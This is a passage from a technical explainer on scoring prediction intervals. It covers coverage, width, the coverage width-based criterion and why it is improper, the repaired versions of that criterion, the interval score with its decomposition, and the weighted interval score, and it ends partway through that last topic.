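| 90% | −31.1 | −8.8 | +6.0 | +9.9 |
| 95% | −27.7 | −6.7 | +3.6 | +5.0 |
| 99% | −18.8 | −2.9 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

At the 99% level, an interval that is 25% too wide has almost the same coverage error as one that is twice the correct width. At the 50% level, coverage can rise by up to 50 percentage points, and doubling the width changes coverage more than halving it. An evaluator who has full predictive distributions and suspects they are too wide should therefore check the 50% intervals, even if users only care about the 90% ones.

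Because coverage cannot exceed 100%, absolute coverage error can be the same for useless intervals as for slightly narrow ones. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome, so at a nominal level of 90% its absolute coverage error is 10 percentage points, the same as for an interval that is 22% too narrow. At the 99% level, it has the same error as an interval that is only 10% too narrow.

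Once coverage is close to 100%, widening the intervals further barely changes it. The forecaster who doubles the width misses about one day in a thousand, and one who multiplies it by ten never misses. Over 100 days, the first has a 90% chance of no misses, so the two records would usually look the same. A long enough unbroken run of hits does show that intervals are too wide, but no run, however long, puts an upper limit on the excess width. A correct forecaster has less than a 2.5% chance of hitting every time in 36 cases at the 90% level, 72 at the 95% level and 368 at the 99% level.

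### When extra width is a sensible margin

Many evaluators accept slight over-coverage. Wibbeke and colleagues describe the ideal PICP as very close to the nominal level or slightly above it. One-sided tests such as Valentin's reject only intervals that are too narrow.

Aiming for slightly more than the nominal coverage makes sense when coverage is likely to drop on new data. In *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to output the two ends of an interval for wind power and electricity demand. They noticed that networks that just reached the nominal level in training often fell slightly short afterwards, so their method aims for 90.2% coverage for a 90% interval. They report that about 85% of the resulting networks had coverage above the nominal level, compared with less than 70% for the other methods they tried.

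Coverage doesn't measure the extra resources that an overly wide interval can require. Suppose a grid operator expects 100 megawatts from a wind farm, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and keeps enough backup to cover a drop to the lower end of the 90% interval. With the correct interval, the operator holds about 16 megawatts in reserve and runs short in 5% of hours. With an interval twice as wide, the operator holds about 33 megawatts and runs short in 0.05% of hours.

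The better reserve depends on prices. Another megawatt of backup is worth holding as long as it costs less than the cost of a missing megawatt times the chance of needing it. The smaller reserve is right if a missing megawatt costs 20 times as much as a reserve megawatt, and the larger one is right if it costs about 2,000 times as much.

An operator who faces the higher ratio should ask for a 99.9% interval, which in this example is the same range as the doubled 90% interval. The stated probability then includes the safety margin, so everyone can see and check it. Hidden margins can also compound. If a forecaster, an analyst and a control room each widen the interval by 25% to be safe, the final interval is almost twice as wide as it should be, and its users may still believe it has a 10% chance of missing.

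In the extreme case, a forecaster can predict that a wind farm's output will be between zero and full capacity. This interval always contains the actual output but is useless for deciding how much backup power to buy.

### Average width

Because coverage can't show how much too wide an interval is, evaluators usually report the mean prediction interval width (MPIW) next to it:

$$\text{MPIW} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - l_i).$$

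MPIW is in the same unit as the outcome, so a width in degrees can't be compared with a width in megawatts. The normalised version, NMPIW (PINAW in some papers), divides MPIW by the range $R$ of the outcomes, the highest observed value minus the lowest.

The range depends only on the smallest and largest outcomes. The ten temperature forecasts at the start of the account of coverage were all 3.2 degrees wide, and the outcomes ran from 11.6 to 18.4 degrees, so the NMPIW is 3.2 / 6.8 = 0.47. If a faulty sensor had recorded 45 degrees on day 6 instead of 18.4, the coverage would still be 80%, because that day's interval had already missed the outcome, and the MPIW would still be 3.2 degrees. But the range would grow to 33.4 degrees and the NMPIW would fall to 0.10, making the same intervals look almost five times as sharp.

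The range also grows with the size of the dataset, because larger samples contain more extreme values. If temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.41, as in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the ideal forecaster has an NMPIW of about 0.46 with 100 cases and 0.30 with 10,000. A fixed divisor, such as the capacity of a wind farm, avoids both problems.

Some researchers average the squared widths and take the square root, which counts wide intervals more heavily. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports this figure for wind power forecasts. It is a questionable choice because it gives less credit to forecasters who adapt their intervals to the conditions. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 2 degrees on unsettled days, and half of the days are calm. Correct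 90% intervals are 3.29 degrees wide on calm days and 6.58 on unsettled days, an average of 4.93. A forecaster who uses one width for every day needs 5.23 degrees to reach 90% coverage overall. The adaptive forecaster is 6% better by average width, but less than 1% better by the root of the average squared width, which is 5.20 against 5.23.

Interval widths are comparable only at the same coverage, because anyone can narrow intervals by letting them miss more outcomes. Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, deal with this by multiplying all of a model's intervals by a common factor, varying that factor, and recording the miss rate and average width at each value. The resulting curve shows how much width the model needs for any miss rate.

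They also compare each model with a simple reference that uses the same forecasts but gives every case the same interval width. In one of their examples, both models had a miss rate of 5%. A Gaussian process, which produces a predictive distribution directly, had intervals with an average width of 1.4, against 2.2 for its reference. Boosted decision trees had an average width of 2.6, against 1.7 for their reference. The trees' forecasts were more accurate, since constant-width intervals around them could be narrower, but the trees' own intervals were 53% wider than the constant ones. The Gaussian process is still the better choice for someone who only needs intervals, because its intervals are the narrowest. The comparison with the reference is more useful to a developer, because it shows that the trees' interval widths need fixing.

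Navrátil and colleagues summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which can hide the benefit of adapting. In the example with calm and unsettled days, the correct adaptive intervals are narrower than constant ones at a miss rate of 10%, but about 10% wider at a miss rate of 50%. Over the full curve these differences cancel exactly, and both areas are 1.20 degrees, so a perfect forecaster would show no gain over constant widths. Navrátil and colleagues also define a partial area for a chosen range of miss rates, which is safer for anyone who uses 90% intervals.

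### One score for coverage and width

Two numbers leave open which forecaster is better when one has higher coverage and the other has narrower intervals. Abbas Khosravi and colleagues combined them in the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Wibbeke and colleagues give in the form published in 2011:

$$\text{CWC} = \text{NMPIW}\cdot\left(1 + \mathbf{1}[\text{PICP} < \lambda]\; e^{-\eta\,(\text{PICP}-\lambda)}\right).$$

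Here $\lambda$ is the nominal level and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, with a proposed value of 50. Lower scores are better. If coverage reaches the nominal level, the score is just the normalised width. If coverage falls short, the exponential term multiplies the width:

| Measured coverage of 90% intervals | CWC as a multiple of the width |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 |
| Just below 90% | 2 |
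| 89% | 2.6 |
| 85% | 13.2 |
| 80% | 149 |

Unlike coverage error, CWC has no ceiling for intervals that are too wide, so each doubling of the width doubles the score. It penalizes intervals that are too narrow far more heavily. In the running example, narrowing the intervals by 20% gives a score 67 times that of the correct forecaster, and halving them gives a score about 2.8 million times as high.

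The sudden doubling of CWC when coverage falls below the nominal level penalizes correct forecasters in small samples, because their coverage often falls just short by chance. With 100 cases, correct 90% intervals have a 42% chance of covering fewer than 90 outcomes and a 7% chance of covering 85 or fewer. Their expected CWC is about 4.3 times their width. Intervals that are 25% too wide almost never fall short, so their expected CWC is only about 1.26 times the correct width. A forecaster judged by CWC on 100 cases can therefore expect a better score by making correct intervals wider.

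A smaller $\eta$ reduces the penalty. With $\eta = 20$, the multiplier at 85% coverage would be 3.7 instead of 13.2. *Nonlinear Modal Interval Regression for Bivariate Data Analysis* (2026) uses $\eta = 20$ in a modified CWC to choose how smooth a model should be, so that a model with slightly low coverage can still be selected if its intervals are much narrower. Neither value of $\eta$ follows from a principle, and evaluators who use different values can rank the same forecasters differently.

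At the other extreme, *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses CWC with $\eta = 50$ as its main measure and sets the nominal level to 100% for bounds that should contain every outcome. Even one miss in a million cases then at least doubles the score.

CWC also gives the best possible score, zero, when both ends of every interval are the same number, because it multiplies the penalty by a width of zero. A forecaster can't reach this score by gradually narrowing the intervals, because in the running example the score only drops below the correct forecaster's when the width is less than about $3 \times 10^{-20}$ of the correct one. But a computer program can set both ends to the same value in one step. Khosravi and colleagues had proposed training neural networks to minimise CWC, and Kabir and colleagues, with Khosravi as a co-author, report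 that such training frequently ended at zero width.

### How intervals can beat the correct ones

An evaluator could easily spot zero-width intervals. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, raised the deeper objection that the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) is not a proper score. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. With an improper score, a forecaster can get a better result by issuing worse forecasts.

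Their example uses an outcome between 0 and 1 with the probability density

$$g(x) = 12\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is highest at the two ends and zero in the middle. The 5% quantile is 0.017 and the 95% quantile is 0.983, so the correct central 90% interval has a width of 0.966. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC is also 0.966.

Now suppose that a forecaster ignores this and chooses intervals at random. With probability 90%, the forecaster issues the full range from 0 to 1, which always contains the outcome. Otherwise, the interval is the single point 0.5, which never contains it. Coverage is again 90%, and the average width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.900. These random intervals have a better CWC than the correct ones, although none of them gives any information about the outcome.

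The shortest interval with a 90% probability, from 0 to 0.964, also does worse than the lottery.

The lottery reduces the average width here because the outcome has an unusual distribution, with most of the probability near the ends, so an interval has to span nearly the whole range to reach 90% coverage. With normal errors, a lottery increases the average width. If the temperature forecaster issued single points on 5% of days, the intervals on the other days would need 94.7% coverage to keep 90% overall, and the average width across all days would rise from 3.29 to 3.68 degrees.

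A forecaster who knows which days are hard to predict can lower the CWC without choosing days at random. Suppose that 5% of days are stormy and have errors ten times as large as on other days. Intervals with 90% coverage on both kinds of day are 3.29 degrees wide on ordinary days and 32.9 on stormy ones, with an average of 4.77. Another forecaster issues a single point on every stormy day and widens the intervals on ordinary days to 3.88 degrees. Overall coverage is still 90% and the average width is only 3.68, so the CWC is 23% lower, even though this forecaster gives no useful interval on the days when people most need a warning. Any score that depends only on overall coverage and average width has the same flaw.

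Uneven coverage can reduce average width even when conditions differ less. In the example with calm and unsettled days, the narrowest intervals with 90% coverage overall have 94% coverage on calm days and 86% on unsettled ones. Their average width is 4.83 degrees, compared with 4.93 for intervals with 90% coverage on both kinds of day.

Kabir and colleagues describe this behaviour in neural networks. Networks trained only on coverage and width tend to produce narrow intervals during sudden rises and falls and make up the lost coverage elsewhere. Their results for 95% intervals of British wind power fit this description. Networks trained on the original CWC had an average width of 5.4% of the range and coverage of 95.1%. Networks trained on a formula that also counts how far outcomes fall outside the intervals had the same coverage and a width of 7.4%. The first group was clearly better by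 CWC, but the outcomes outside its intervals missed them by an average of 1.23% of the range, more than twice the second group's 0.53%.

Pinson and Tastu were commenting on a series of papers that had used CWC to compare forecasts of electricity demand, prices and wind power. They concluded that the results were hard to judge, and recommended existing proper scores, such as the one Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, now known as the interval score.

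### The reply and the repaired formulas

A second critical comment, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*, appeared in the same journal issue. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion*, answered both with an analysis of how CWC had affected their published intervals and a discussion of alternatives. Kabir and colleagues credit this reply with a new formula that adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying by it:

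$$\text{CWC} = \text{NMPIW} + \mathbf{1}[\text{PICP} < \lambda]\; e^{-\eta\,(\text{PICP}-\lambda)}.$$

With this version, zero-width intervals have an enormous score instead of a perfect one. Kabir and colleagues write that it resolved most of the controversy, but it does not answer Pinson and Tastu's main objection. In their example, the correct intervals and the lottery both have exactly 90% coverage, so neither receives a penalty, and the scores are still 0.966 for the correct intervals and 0.900 for the lottery.

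The additive formula also creates a new problem, because the penalty jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as coverage falls below the nominal level. Normalised widths are rarely above 1, so almost any shortfall outweighs almost any difference in width. Li and colleagues give an example with $\eta = 15$ and a nominal level of 90%. Intervals with 89% coverage and a normalised width of 0.05 score 1.212, which is worse than the 0.300 for intervals with 90% coverage and a width of 0.30. They argue that the first set is obviously better. They are right for their sample sizes, since each of their main test sets had 288 cases, which gives 90% coverage a standard error of about 1.8 points and puts a one-point shortfall well within chance variation.

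Normalisation also matters more in the additive formula. If one faulty reading stretches the range, it shrinks the widths but not the penalties, which can change the ranking of forecasters. In the original formula, the same reading shrinks every forecaster's score by the same proportion, so the ranking on that dataset stays the same.

Li and colleagues went back to multiplication and added a small constant to the width, so that the score can't reach zero when coverage is too low:

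$$\text{CWC} = \begin{cases}\beta\cdot\text{NMPIW} & \text{if PICP} \ge \lambda,\\ (\alpha + \beta\cdot\text{NMPIW})\left(1 + e^{-\eta\,(\text{PICP}-\lambda)}\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With their settings, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 6$, the narrow intervals in their example score 0.86 and the wide ones 1.8, which reverses the ranking. They also trained networks with each formula on three wind power datasets, and theirs gave higher coverage and narrower intervals every time. On one dataset, coverage rose from 77% to 99% while the width fell by about a third. These results are weaker support than they appear, because intervals with more coverage and less width would also score better on the additive formula, so the search with that formula had probably stopped before it found its best answer.

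Kabir and colleagues describe a simpler fix that subtracts 1 from the additive penalty, so that it starts at zero and grows smoothly. In Li's example the scores become 0.212 and 0.300, and the narrow intervals get the better score without any new constants.

The 2023 paper *Computation of Ultra-Short-Term Prediction Intervals of the Power Prosumption* measures the shortfall relative to the nominal miss rate and multiplies the width by

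$$\max\left(1,\; e^{-\mu\,\frac{\text{PICP}-\lambda}{1-\lambda}}\right).$$

The constant $\mu$ makes the multiplier 10 when intervals miss ten times as often as stated. That is a reasonable penalty for 99% intervals, which reach it at 90% coverage. But 90% intervals would have to miss every outcome to miss ten times as often as stated, so their multiplier can never exceed 10. In the running example, intervals a tenth of the correct width would contain only 13% of outcomes but still score better than the correct ones.

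Two other approaches change what the formula measures. *PIVEN* (2020), a method for training neural networks, averages the width only over intervals that contain their outcome, so that training doesn't push intervals that have already missed to shrink further. It also adds a quadratic penalty for missing the nominal coverage. Kabir and colleagues add a term for the average distance by which missed outcomes fall outside their intervals, and a squared penalty for any departure from their target coverage, including coverage that is too high.

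The results for Pinson and Tastu's outcome, with $\eta = 50$ for the first two formulas and the published settings for the others, are:

| Formula (lower is better) | Correct intervals | Lottery | Always a single point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CWC | 0.966 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Additive CWC | 0.966 | 0.900 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Li and colleagues | 5.79 | 5.40 | 73,000 |
| Penalty relative to the miss rate | 0.966 | 0.900 | 0 |
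| Width of hits only, as in *PIVEN* | 0.966 | 1.000 | undefined |
| Width plus miss distance, from Kabir and colleagues | 0.98 | 1.28 | 814 |

Only the last two rank the correct intervals first. The width of hits alone still favors the forecaster who gives up on stormy days, whose hits average 3.88 degrees wide, compared with 4.77 for the honest one. Adding the miss distance helps, because a single point on a stormy day misses by about 8 degrees on average. The sum is 7.9 degrees for the forecaster who gives up and 5.4 for the honest one. Kabir and colleagues average the distance over missed cases only, though, so the average can still be small when there are many near misses and a few enormous ones.

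Despite these weaknesses, Wibbeke and colleagues found the 2011 formula to be one of the two most dependable measures in their 2026 benchmark.

### A different formula with the same name

MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, also has a measure called the coverage width-based criterion. According to MAPIE's *How to measure conformal prediction performance?*, the formula is

$$\text{CWC} = (1 - \text{mean width})\cdot e^{-\eta\,(\text{PICP}-\lambda)^2}.$$

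Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 1. Because of the squared term, coverage above the nominal level lowers the score as much as coverage the same distance below it. The penalty for over-coverage is limited because coverage cannot exceed 100%, but the width factor keeps falling as the intervals get wider.

The width has to be a fraction of the outcome range for this score to work. If widths were in degrees, the first factor would be negative for any average width above 1 degree, and poor coverage would then raise the score toward zero.

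If temperatures in the running example have a range of 10 degrees and $\eta$ is 50, the correct intervals have a MAPIE score of 0.67. Intervals that are 20% too narrow score 0.50 and intervals that are 25% too wide score 0.49, so the formula treats moderate errors in either direction about equally. Halving the width gives 0.007 and doubling it gives 0.21. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the lottery still scores higher than the correct intervals, with 0.100 against 0.034.

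A paper that reports a "CWC" without its formula is hard to interpret, because lower is better on the original measure but higher is better in MAPIE. On the original measure, the forecaster whose intervals are half the correct width scores about 920,000 and the correct forecaster scores 0.33. A reader who assumed that higher was better would choose the wrong forecaster.

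## The interval score and its limits

The score that Pinson and Tastu recommended in place of the coverage width-based criterion grades each forecast separately and then averages the results. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972, and most evaluators now use the form that Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave it in 2007. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, the interval score is

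$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}[y<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}[y>u].$$

Lower scores are better. If the interval contains the outcome, the score is the interval's width. If it misses, the score is the width plus $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end, where $\alpha$ is the stated miss rate. The factor $2/\alpha$ is 20 for a 90% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval.

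The ten temperature intervals that illustrated coverage were all 3.2 degrees wide. On day 3 the temperature was 0.4 degrees below the interval, which adds 8 to that day's score, and on day 6 it was 0.2 degrees above, which adds 4. The average score is 3.2 + 12/10 = 4.4 degrees. Because the penalty grows with the size of the miss, a single bad reading can dominate the average. If a faulty sensor had recorded 45 degrees on day 6, the average would be 57.6, and that one miss would account for more than 90% of it.

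### Why the best ends are quantiles

Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of an interval by a small amount. The width grows by that amount every time. Whenever the outcome lies above the interval, the penalty shrinks by $2/\alpha$ times as much. The change therefore pays off if the chance of an outcome above $u$ is more than $\alpha/2$, and makes things worse if the chance is less. In symbols, the slope of the expected score is

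$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{IS}_\alpha] = 1 - \frac{2}{\alpha}\,P(Y>u).$$

As the upper end $u$ increases, the expected interval score falls until $P(Y>u)=\alpha/2$ and then rises. The same argument applies to the lower end. For a 90% interval, the best ends are therefore the 5% and 95% quantiles, which form the central interval. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the central interval of the distribution they believe in, so the score is proper. Brehmer and Gneiting note that this holds for any distribution with a finite mean.

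The penalties for outcomes below and above the interval can use different factors. In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) give the general rule that, with factors $\lambda_l$ below and $\lambda_u$ above, the best interval runs from the $1/\lambda_l$ quantile to the $1-1/\lambda_u$ quantile. For example, factors of 40 below and 13.3 above give an interval from the 2.5% to the 92.5% quantile. This is also a 90% interval, and it suits a user for whom low outcomes are more dangerous.

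An evaluator can get other proper scores for central intervals by applying the same increasing function to the interval's ends and the outcome before scoring. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the interval score is essentially the only one that treats both sides alike and doesn't change when the forecasts and outcomes shift by the same amount.

### What errors in width cost

In the running example, where the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the expected scores of 90% intervals are:

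| Width factor | Width | Average penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 4.62 | 6.27 |
| 0.8 | 2.63 | 1.76 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 1.25 | 4.11 | 0.29 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 6.58 | 0.01 | 6.58 |

Intervals half and twice the correct width have about the same interval score, whereas the absolute coverage error was three times as large for the half-width intervals. The score also has no upper limit for intervals that are too wide, and intervals ten times the correct width score 32.9.

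This balance holds only near the 90% level. At the 99% level, half-width intervals score 3.7 times as much as correct ones, and double-width intervals score 1.8 times as much. At the 50% level, halving the width raises the score by only 6% and doubling it by only 19%, so the score hardly changes when intervals are much too narrow.

The tricks that exploit the coverage width-based criterion do not work on the interval score, where lower is better. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the correct intervals have an expected score of 0.98 and the lottery has 1.65. The forecaster who issued single points on stormy days scores about 12.0, compared with 6.0 for the honest forecaster.

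The score also works for counts, where coverage can be misleading. Brehmer and Gneiting give the example of an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Four different ranges qualify as a central 80% interval, with coverage from 80% (1 to 2) to 100% (0 to 3). All four have an expected score of 3, because each extra unit of width reduces the expected penalty by one unit. A coverage test would eventually reject a forecaster who always issued the widest interval, even though that forecast is correct.

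### Width, misses below and misses above

The three terms of the formula can be averaged separately. For the ten temperature forecasts, the width contributes 3.2 degrees, the penalty for outcomes below the interval 0.8 and the penalty for outcomes above it 0.4. Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021), recommend plotting the three parts as stacked bars, so that readers can see whether a forecaster's poor score comes from wide intervals or from misses on one side.

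Bracher and colleagues describe the width as a measure of sharpness and the penalties as a measure of calibration. The second description is only roughly right, because even a perfect forecaster incurs penalties, which make up 0.84 of the score of 4.13 in the running example. Unequal penalties on the two sides don't prove bias either. For the exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean of ten minutes, the correct central 90% interval is 29.4 minutes wide. Although 5% of waits fall on each side, waits above the interval add 10 minutes to the average score and waits below it add 0.3. This is because waits above the interval miss it by ten minutes on average, while waits below it miss by at most about half a minute.

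### A low score does not show calibration

The interval score reflects both calibration and how much the forecaster knows. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the climatological forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an expected score of 5.83. A forecaster who uses the current state of the atmosphere but understates the standard deviation as 0.8 has an expected score of 4.39, although the 90% intervals cover only 81% of outcomes. The overconfident forecaster has the better (lower) score, and most users would be better off with those forecasts. But the better score is not evidence that the 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

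The model with the better score also had the larger coverage error in real forecasts of influenza in the 2016/2017 season. Bracher and colleagues scored these forecasts with a version of the interval score that combines many levels. Two models issued intervals of similar width, but one had an average score of 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35, where lower is better. The 80% intervals of the better-scoring model contained every outcome, while those of the other contained 88%.

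There is also no single value that marks a good score. An average of 4.39 is poor when errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree, but no forecaster can expect to reach it when the standard deviation is 2 degrees, because even the correct intervals then average 8.25. With 100 independent cases, the standard error of the correct forecaster's average score is about 0.34, which is larger than the difference between that forecaster and the one who understates the spread. Comparing two forecasters on the same days removes part of this chance variation.

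### Cooke's coins

Cooke (2022) raises a more basic objection in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which responds to Bracher and colleagues' paper. In his example, an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The standard proper scores give this expert the same score for heads as for tails, so the total is the same for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the expert is wrong about the coin. Cooke concludes that scores for individual forecasts are generally unfit for evaluating experts or deciding how to combine them.

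Prediction intervals have a similar problem. If all 100 outcomes fall inside the temperature forecaster's 90% intervals, the average score is 3.29, the lowest possible for these intervals. This would happen to a correct forecaster about three times in 100,000, so it is strong evidence that the intervals are too wide.

The objection rules out using one forecaster's score as a test of calibration, but it is much weaker against using scores to compare forecasters. After 100 heads in a row, a rival who gave heads a 90% chance each time has an average squared error of 0.01, while the expert who said 50% has 0.25. We can tell from the scores alone who forecast better, but not whether the worse forecaster was miscalibrated.

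Cooke's examples with intervals are less persuasive. For an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, the central 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, the central 80% interval has 0.90 and the central 2% interval has 0.51. An expert who wanted a low score would therefore choose a very low nominal level, but evaluators normally set the level. Cooke acknowledges that a fixed 90% level rules out the most extreme case, in which the expert gives the single point 0.5, because that point would then have an expected score of 5.

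Bracher and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), published seven months after the comment, fixes two miscalculated scores and some plotted curves but does not mention the objection. The original paper does, however, use PIT histograms to check calibration separately from the scores. *Probabilistic solar forecasting* (Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz, 2023) makes this separation explicit. It calls proper scores "omnibus" measures for comparing forecasts and uses PIT histograms and similar diagrams to check calibration.

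### Separating miscalibration from skill

An evaluator can also extract a measure of miscalibration from the score itself. The method compares three sets of forecasts: the ones the forecaster issued, the same forecasts after an ideal correction, and a single constant forecast based on all the outcomes. The average score then splits into

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}.$$

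Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, so it depends only on the outcomes. Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on that score, and miscalibration is how much worse the uncorrected forecasts score than the corrected ones. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) sets out this decomposition for a broad class of scores.

It answers the coin objection. With 50 heads and 50 tails, the expert's average squared error of 0.25 is all uncertainty, because no constant forecast could have done better. With 100 heads, uncertainty is zero because a constant forecast of 100% would have been perfect, so the whole 0.25 is miscalibration.

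Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, extended the method to the interval score. The corrected interval runs between the 5% and 95% quantiles of the outcomes on all occasions when the forecaster issued that particular interval. With unlimited data from Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the 90% intervals give:

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Score |
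|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5.83 | 1.71 | 0 | 4.13 |
| Climatological | 5.83 | 0 | 0 | 5.83 |
| Knows the state, standard deviation stated as 0.8 | 5.83 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 4.39 |
| Knows the state, intervals twice the correct width | 5.83 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 6.58 |

The last forecaster knows as much as the ideal one but issues intervals so wide that a constant interval would score better.

In real data, most intervals occur only once, so an evaluator can't group outcomes by interval. Allen and colleagues instead assume that higher intervals go with higher outcomes. An interval is higher than another if both of its ends are at least as high. The method can't rank two intervals when one lies inside the other. They fit the distributions that agree best with the outcomes under this ordering and read the corrected intervals from them. They advise at least 500 cases.

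The ordering assumption can fail. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, a forecaster that got the sign of the atmospheric state wrong every time scored 14.55, compared with 4.23 for the ideal forecaster. Its forecasts contained full information about the state, since reversing the sign would have made them ideal, but their measured discrimination was zero. Such forecasts are unlikely in practice.

Allen and colleagues also applied the method to eight ways of making 90% intervals on three public datasets. All eight had roughly the right coverage on every dataset. On the smallest dataset, which covers pupils' achievement in Tennessee and has 433 test cases, most had more miscalibration than discrimination and so did worse than a constant interval. On the two larger datasets, which cover bicycle rentals and comments on Facebook posts, the neural networks trained to predict quantiles had the best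 scores. Interval methods with similar discrimination differed in miscalibration.

Measured miscalibration was above zero for every method, but this alone is weak evidence of miscalibration. The correction is fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring, so the corrected forecasts always score at least as well as the originals, and even the ideal forecaster in the simulation had some measured miscalibration. The 433 cases are also fewer than the recommended minimum. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, developed significance tests for the miscalibration and discrimination of quantile forecasts and other single-number forecasts. They correct the forecasts with a straight line instead of a flexible curve. Because the interval score is a sum of two quantile scores, an evaluator could test each end of an interval this way. Applying the tests to survey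 forecasts of inflation, they found that forecasts could differ significantly in discrimination even when their overall scores did not.

### Shortest intervals lose points

A forecaster who issues correct but non-central intervals gets a worse interval score than one who issues central intervals. For the exponential waiting time, the central 90% interval has an expected score of 39.7, while the shortest 90% interval has 43.0, although it is more than six minutes narrower.

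An incorrect interval can even beat a correct one. Askanazi and colleagues consider an outcome between 0 and 1 whose most likely values are close to 0, and two forecasters who each issue 75% intervals:

| | Width | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 75% interval | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Central 75% interval with both ends too high | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |

The second interval is wider and misses too often, but it has the better score because its ends are closer to the quantiles that give the best expected score. This ranking is appropriate if the evaluator asked for central intervals. If the evaluator asked only for "a 75% interval", the first forecaster provided one and still got the worse score.

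### Intervals of unstated type

Askanazi and colleagues argue that this problem has no satisfactory solution when the evaluator knows only the nominal level. They require a score to trade width against coverage sensibly and to have its best expected value at the shortest interval with the right coverage. The evaluator should also be able to calculate the score without knowing how the outcomes arise or which quantiles the forecasters used. They show that each of the leading candidates fails a requirement.

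One option is to discard every forecaster whose coverage is too low and choose the narrowest intervals among the rest. This gives no ranking when all the forecasters have low coverage, as they often do. The interval score still ranks them but, as the 75% intervals show, it can fail the first requirement when outcomes are skewed.

The remaining candidates use only the interval's width and whether it contains the outcome. A simple version multiplies the width by a constant and subtracts 1 if the interval contains the outcome. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1 degree, a constant of 0.103 makes the correct 90% interval the best one. But under the same constant, the best interval has only 75% coverage if the standard deviation is 2, and is a single point if it is 4. The right constant depends on the spread of the errors, which is what the forecaster is supposed to estimate. Askanazi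 and colleagues call the collapse to a point Casella's paradox. More elaborate formulas avoid the collapse, but their constants still depend on the unknown distribution.

They describe the problem as "perhaps unsolvable", and Brehmer and Gneiting later proved that it is unsolvable for many kinds of outcome. One of their examples shows why. Suppose distribution A spreads 90% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the remaining 10% between 2 and 5. Distribution B is the same except that it spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 for A and 0 to 2 for B. For any blend of the two, even one with a tiny share of B, it is 0 to 2, because less than 90% of the probability lies below 1.

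Under A, a suitable score would have to give the interval from 0 to 1 a better expected value than the interval from 0 to 2, by some definite margin. Adding a tiny share of B changes the expected scores only slightly, so 0 to 1 would still score better even though the correct interval is now 0 to 2. Therefore, no suitable score exists. Brehmer and Gneiting extended this result to broader families of distributions, but the question remains open for mixtures of normal distributions.

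Askanazi and colleagues advise evaluators to ask for full predictive distributions instead of intervals, since distributions also contain more information. Their argument is strongest for intervals already published without a stated type. An evaluator who is still setting the rules can take the simpler option of asking explicitly for the 5% and 95% quantiles. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend central intervals for this reason. The dispute does not arise for symmetric distributions with a single peak.

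### Many levels at once

Asking for several central intervals gives the evaluator much of the information in a full distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in the United States, asked each team for a median and 11 intervals with levels from 10% to 98%. To grade all of them together, Bracher and colleagues use the weighted interval score (WIS). With $K$ intervals and a median $m$, it is

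$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalty, so an outcome one degree outside an interval adds the same amount at every level. The weighted interval score is proper because each of its terms is proper.

With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard proper score for full distributions:

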